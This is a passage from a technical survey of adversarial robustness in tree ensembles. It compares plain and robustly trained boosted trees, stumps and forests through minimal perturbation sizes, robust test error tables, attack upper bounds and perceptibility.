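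The main drawback of Andriushchenko and Hein's method is its training time, which in the worst case grows with the square of the number of training examples, while XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than linearly. Across the six datasets, their method took between about 70 and 1,300 times as long as plain boosting. Chen and colleagues' method took at most about eight times as long as plain boosting, because it computes only four scores per candidate. However, its gains in robustness were unreliable, and Gerlach and colleagues could not explain why. Groot trained in a few seconds or less and gave nearly the same robustness as Andriushchenko and Hein's method. Groot is the better choice when a random forest will do and the longer checking time noted earlier is acceptable.

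## Comparing perturbation sizes in plain and robust models

Robust training should push adversarial examples further from the original inputs. Computing minimal perturbations for the same inputs on a plain model and a robust one tests this directly. The result depends on choices such as which inputs to count and how to summarise the perturbation sizes.

### From minima to error rates

For test input $i$, let $r_i$ be the size of its minimal perturbation, with $r_i = 0$ if the model already misclassifies it. Andriushchenko and Hein define the robust test error at radius $\varepsilon$ as the share of the $n$ test inputs whose minimum lies within that radius:

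$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[r_i \le \varepsilon].$$

At radius 0 this is the clean error, the error rate on unaltered inputs, and it never falls as the radius grows. (If successful changes can come arbitrarily close to size $r_i$ but none has exactly that size, the input is still safe at radius $r_i$.) The minima for all test inputs give the whole curve of error against radius, while a robust test error at one radius gives a single point on it.

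That point can be unrepresentative. Suppose ten images have these minima:

- Plain model: 0, 0.004, 0.004, 0.008, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.06, 0.25, 0.40.
- Robust model, with a training radius of 0.3: 0, 0, 0.12, 0.302, 0.303, 0.303, 0.304, 0.305, 0.31, 0.35.

| Radius | Plain model's error | Robust model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 30% |
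| 0.31 | 90% | 90% |

At radius 0.3 the robust model makes a third as many errors as the plain model, but at 0.31 it makes as many. Two thirds of its errors at 0.3 are images it misclassifies without any perturbation, so it helps to report those separately. Averages also lose information. The plain model's mean minimal perturbation is 0.078, about five times its median of 0.015, because two images need much larger perturbations than the rest.

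A comparison should use the same inputs for both models. Chen and colleagues averaged each model's minima over the inputs that model classified correctly, so the average for a less accurate model leaves out more inputs, probably ones that were close to the wrong class. On cod-rna, the average minimum was 0.054 for their robust model and 0.034 for the plain one, with accuracies of 88.0% and 96.5%. Counting each misclassified input as zero reduces the robust model's advantage from a factor of 1.59 to about 1.45. Kantchelian and colleagues avoided this problem by using 100 images that all their models classified correctly, though this leaves out the harder images.

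The norm, the scale of the features and their allowed range also have to match. The type of solution has to match too, because an exact minimum for one model is not comparable with an attack's result for the other. If the solver stops early on an image, the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation is known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound. The image then counts as an error at radii at or above the upper bound, as safe at radii below the lower bound, and as undecided in between. Leaving such images out could bias the comparison, since the images that take longest to solve may not be typical.

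### Robust test errors from 2019

Andriushchenko and Hein trained each model on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to choose the number of trees. They computed exact robust test errors on the full test sets, using the stump method for stumps and the yes-or-no solver for trees of depth four. The test radius equaled the training radius. Each cell gives the clean error, then the robust test error, in percent.

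| Data | Radius | Plain stumps | Robust stumps | Plain trees | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 / 99.9 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Digits 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 85.4 | 0.7 / 3.6 | 0.1 / 90.7 | 0.2 / 1.3 |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 / 98.5 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Signs, 100 or roadworks | 0.031 | 1.1 / 9.9 | 2.0 / 6.7 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 2.6 / 4.7 |
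| Signs, 30 or 70 | 0.031 | 11.3 / 53.7 | 12.9 / 27.6 | 14.2 / 31.4 | 13.8 / 20.9 |

The test set for telling 2s from 6s has 1,990 images. Almost all of them have an adversarial example within 0.3 for the plain stumps, compared with about 183 for the robust stumps. But the robust stumps misclassify about 26 more unaltered images.

The cost on this pair of digits shrinks as the trees get deeper:

| Tree depth | Plain trees | Robust trees |
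|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 / 100 | 1.2 / 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| 8 | 0.4 / 95.1 | 0.4 / 3.0 |

At depth eight, robust training does not increase clean error, though this doesn't hold in every case. Andriushchenko and Hein found that depth eight improved on depth four for only some of their datasets.

Gerlach and colleagues' 2025 tabular results also cover one radius per dataset, so we can't tell from them, or from the 2019 results, how far beyond that radius the minima lie.

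### Average minima

Chen and colleagues used Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program to compute the average minimal L-infinity perturbation for models trained with XGBoost and for models trained with their own robust split score. Ijcnn1 is a two-class benchmark with 22 features.

| Data | Training radius | Plain mean | Robust mean | Plain accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
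| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Cod-rna | 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |

Both digit models have 1,000 trees, with a depth of four in the plain model and six in the robust one. Their averages cover 100 images. The plain model's average is close to the 0.057 that Chen and colleagues found over 500 images in their verification paper. They also trained random forests on these digits, and robust training raised the average from 0.121 to 0.341.

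The average minimal perturbation exceeds the training radius only on the digit and breast cancer data. On cod-rna it is about a quarter of the training radius. The training radius is therefore a target that training may miss, depending on the method and on whether the data leave room for safe thresholds.

An average constrains the distribution a little. Sizes can't be negative, so a mean of 0.064 over 100 images means that at most 21 of them have minima of 0.3 or more. The robust digit model's mean of 0.315 can be combined with a result from Andriushchenko and Hein, who trained their own model with Chen and colleagues' method and found an exact robust test error of 6.9% at radius 0.3, including 0.5% clean errors. If the two models are similar, about 94% of the correctly classified images have minima above 0.3, and those minima can average at most 0.337. Most of them must then be only slightly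 larger than the training radius, much as in the ten-image example.

Chen and colleagues also measured the digit models with a general attack that needs only the model's predictions. The average distance it found was 0.168 for the plain model, 2.6 times the true minimum, and 0.406 for the robust model, 1.3 times the true minimum. Robust training therefore appeared to increase the distance by a factor of 2.4 instead of the true 4.9.

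The number of trees also affects attack size. The plain ten-digit MNIST model had an average attack size of 0.033 with 20 trees and 0.072 with 200, so a defence that also changes the number of trees could seem to work when it does not. Here the difference is too large for the number of trees to explain, since the robust model already had an average of 0.330 with 20 trees. Chen and colleagues also varied the depth of plain models, and none came close to the robust ones, however shallow the trees were.

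Training for L-infinity robustness also increased the average size of the smallest adversarial perturbations in the L1 and L2 norms. On the digits 2 and 6, the average exact L1 minimum rose from 0.721 to 1.843 and the average L2 minimum from 0.182 to 0.781.

The L1 averages also limit how few pixels even the sparsest L-infinity minimal perturbations can change on average. If an L-infinity minimal perturbation of size $r$ changes $k$ pixels, its L1 size is at most $kr$, so the image's L1 minimum is also at most $kr$. Dividing the average L1 minimum by the average L-infinity minimum therefore gives a lower bound on the average of $k$, weighted by $r$. If both averages come from the same images, the bound is about 11 pixels for the plain model and 6 for the robust one. Because these are only lower bounds, they don't show that the plain model's perturbations change more pixels than the robust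 model's.

### Reading the pictured examples

Andriushchenko and Hein print the L-infinity size above each adversarial example they picture. The sizes are exact for stumps, and they are extremely small for the plain stump models. The sizes for trees of depth four come from the cube attack, so they are upper bounds on the minimum.

The sizes below are upper bounds on the true minima, so a tiny size shows that the minimum is also tiny. Among the plain trees for the digits 1 and 5, five examples have sizes of 0.004 or 0.008, which are one and two grey levels. For 2 and 6, four examples have a size of 0.020, or five grey levels, and another has a size of 0.059.

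Large upper bounds are harder to interpret. Two other examples for the plain trees on 1 and 5 have sizes of 0.375 and 0.504, larger than for most of the robust trees. These match 3/8 and 129/256, which a search would produce by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1. A search that ends at 129/256 must have failed at 1/2, after which it never tries a smaller size. Since the cube attack missed about a third of the vulnerable images of this pair at radius 0.3, it may well have missed smaller adversarial examples in these two cases.

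Most of the pictured sizes for the robust trees are 0.303 or 0.305, with one at 0.490. The exact solver proved 96.2% of the test images of 2 and 6 safe at radius 0.3, which gives a lower bound on the minimum for those images. If one of them has a pictured size of 0.303, its minimum lies between 0.300 and 0.303, even though neither the attack nor the yes-or-no check computes a minimum.

The pictures also include trees trained on attacked examples. On 2 and 6, several images need changes of 0.500 to fool these trees, which makes the trees look more robust than those trained on the bound. But their exact robust test error at 0.3 is 15.1%, compared with 3.8% for the trees trained on the bound. Both observations could be accurate if the minimal changes for the attack-trained model vary more in size, with more images below 0.3 and more far above it. The sizes of 0.500 could also be larger than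 the true minima, since a search that succeeds at 1/2 and then fails at every smaller radius it tries ends at 1/2.

### Traffic signs, where the difference is small

On MNIST, the minimal perturbations were tiny for plain models and near 0.3 for robust ones. The traffic signs do not show this pattern. For thirteen of the pictured signs, the minimal perturbation was larger for the robust trees in six cases, smaller in five and the same size in two. The median was 0.125 for both kinds of model.

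One reason is the training radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. On the signs for 100 and roadworks, the plain trees were already correct and safe at that radius for 94% of the test images. Robust training does not reward making the minimal perturbations for those images larger, and 0.125 is already about four times the training radius.

Many of the sizes the attack found are exactly 1/8 or 1/4, the values where a halving search stops if it succeeds once and then fails at all smaller radii. The true minima are unlikely to fall on these fractions so often, and some are probably much smaller, so we can't tell from the pictures whether the distributions overlap as much as they seem to.

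The exact errors in the table of 2019 results are better evidence, and they show a modest benefit. For the signs 30 and 70, robust training reduced the trees' robust test error from 31.4% to 20.9% and slightly lowered their clean error. For 100 and roadworks, robust error fell from 6.0% to 4.7%, but clean error rose from 0.9% to 2.6%. Of the 1,380 test images for this second pair, about 18 fewer are misclassified or have an adversarial example within the radius, but about 23 more are misclassified without any attack. The plain model is therefore the better choice for this pair if few attacks are expected.

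Two other defences increased the robust test error on this pair of signs. It was 6.0% for the plain model, 8.4% for trees trained on attacked examples, and 9.7% for trees from Chen and colleagues' method. The two defended models had clean errors of only 1.0% and 1.5%, so the increase comes mostly from images that they classify correctly until an attacker changes them.

### What a viewer can see

A change of 0.004 is one of the 255 steps between black and white, and few people would notice it in a photograph. A change of 0.303 is about 77 steps, enough to turn a black pixel dark grey. A norm measures the numerical size of a change, not how visible it is, so these figures suggest but don't show that plain models change their predictions after invisible perturbations and robust models only after visible ones.

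Turning a single MNIST pixel from black to white gives an L2 size of 1. Raising all 784 pixels of a black image by 1/28, or about nine grey levels, gives the same L2 size, because $\sqrt{784} = 28$. The L-infinity sizes of these two changes are 1 and about 0.036. The first change adds a clearly visible white dot. The second makes the whole image slightly lighter, which a viewer might miss without the original beside it.

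Perturbations of the same L-infinity size can also look very different. Changing six pixels by 0.303 leaves a few grey dots, while changing every background pixel by that amount turns the background grey. Both perturbations can be minimal for the same image if the ensemble doesn't test the extra pixels.

How visible a changed pixel is also depends on its position and on the contrast of the image. A grey pixel beside the soft edge of a stroke may look like part of the stroke, but in an empty corner it looks like a flaw. Andriushchenko and Hein could see the changes to traffic signs mainly in photographs with natural contrast and found them harder to spot in low-contrast ones.

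A person may notice that an image has changed without seeing the other class in it. For Andriushchenko and Hein's robust stumps, the changes are visible and fall where the other digit would have ink, so they look less arbitrary than those for the plain stumps, but they do not produce a convincing digit of the other class. Chen and colleagues claim slightly more for one example from a robust ten-digit model, in which they could "vaguely see a number 8". That model had 200 trees of depth eight, and the example came from an attack, so a smaller and less suggestive change may exist.

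These are the researchers' own impressions. In a proper test, people would view original and altered images in random order and say which digit they see and whether the image has been altered. The test would vary both the number of changed pixels and the size of the change. Until someone runs such a test on a given model, "imperceptible" is a reasonable description of a one-level change but a guess for most larger ones.

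### The 2016 benchmark

Kantchelian and colleagues compared tree ensembles with other kinds of classifier on the digits 2 and 6. The seven models were boosted trees, a random forest, two linear models, a small neural network, a support vector machine (which scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples) and a "convex polytope machine", which has 30 linear scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. All except the linear models had similar, very low error rates, but those rates are probably a little too low because Kantchelian and colleagues tuned the models on the test set.

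For each of the 100 shared images, researchers looked for the smallest change, measured in each of the four norms, that flipped each model's prediction. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool in every norm, and the support vector machine was the hardest to fool.

The minimal perturbation sizes are exact for the trees, the linear models and the polytope machine. For the neural network and the support vector machine, they are upper bounds found by approximate searches, so part of the gap between these two models and the trees could be due to the search. The search can't explain the gap between the trees and the polytope machine, because both results are exact. Boosted trees were therefore less robust than at least one other model of similar accuracy.

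### Training against changes to a few pixels

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to make the boosted trees more robust by training them on adversarial examples that changed a limited number of pixels. Their method differed between the first and final versions of the paper, so the numbers from the two versions should not be mixed.

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| When they generated attacks | after training each complete model | before adding each tree |
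| Pixels an attack could change | 10 | 28 |
| Rounds | 60 | 1,000 |
| Altered images | over 700,000, all kept for later rounds | over 11 million, new ones each round |
| Tree depth | 4, as in the plain model | 6, up from 4 |
| Result under L0 | median rose from 8 pixels to 30 | more robust than the support vector machine |
| Result under L1, L2 and L-infinity | less robust | less robust |

In the first version, the researchers attacked all 11,876 training images, added the altered copies with their correct labels, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the process. The first few rounds made the model easier to fool, but the median number of pixels that had to change to fool it later rose to 30, about twice the median for the polytope machine. The retrained models also tended to make fewer errors on unaltered test images.

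The final version calls its method adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, the training program alters every training image to lower the current ensemble's margin as far as it can within the pixel budget. It fits the new tree to the original and altered images together, then discards the altered ones, so the training set never exceeds 24,000 images. Kantchelian and colleagues chose a budget of 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, because they judged that changing so few pixels could not make a handwritten 2 look like a 6. The hardened model was slightly more accurate than the plain one, though it needed deeper trees to reach an acceptable error rate.

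The final paper reports its L0 result in a box plot without stating a median, so the figures of 8 and 30 apply only to the earlier procedure. The solver also could not finish on the hardened model, so its results there are upper bounds. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, these bounds are below the plain model's exact minimums, so the hardened model's true minimums must be too, and the loss of robustness is real. Under L0, the hardened model's upper bound is larger, which doesn't prove that its true minimum is larger. The better evidence for the L0 gain comes from the first version, where exact solutions were still possible, although they took up to several hours each.

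The weak early trees that Chen and colleagues blame can't fully explain the losses in the other norms. In the first version, every new model trained from its first tree on all the attacks collected so far, but its robustness under L1, L2 and L-infinity still fell.

A likelier cause is that L0 attacks limit how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. An attacker who can set a pixel to any value can cross a threshold at 0.5 as easily as one at 0.004, so training on these attacks doesn't push thresholds away from the data. It does push the model to spread its decision over more pixels, so that changing a few isn't enough. A small change can then cross more thresholds at once.

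Two made-up stump ensembles show how this could happen. Both have a margin of 1.0 on an image. In ensemble A, changing any of five pixels can lower the margin by 0.4, and the pixels' values are 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18 away from their thresholds. In ensemble B, changing any of fifty pixels can lower the margin by 0.1, and each pixel's value is 0.004 away from its threshold.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
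|---|---|---|
| L0 minimum | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
| L1 minimum | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| L2 minimum | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| L-infinity minimum | 0.10 | 0.004 |

Ensemble B is more than three times as robust under L0 but much less robust under the other three norms. We would learn whether the real model changed in this way by comparing the thresholds of the plain and hardened models, as Andriushchenko and Hein did for theirs.

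L-infinity training works better across norms, because an image that is safe against every change of L-infinity size 0.3 or less is also safe against changes of L1 or L2 size up to 0.3. A minimum of 30 changed pixels gives no such guarantee, since each pixel could change by a single grey level. An L-infinity minimum of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example must change more than one pixel, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' single-pixel results for robust stumps.
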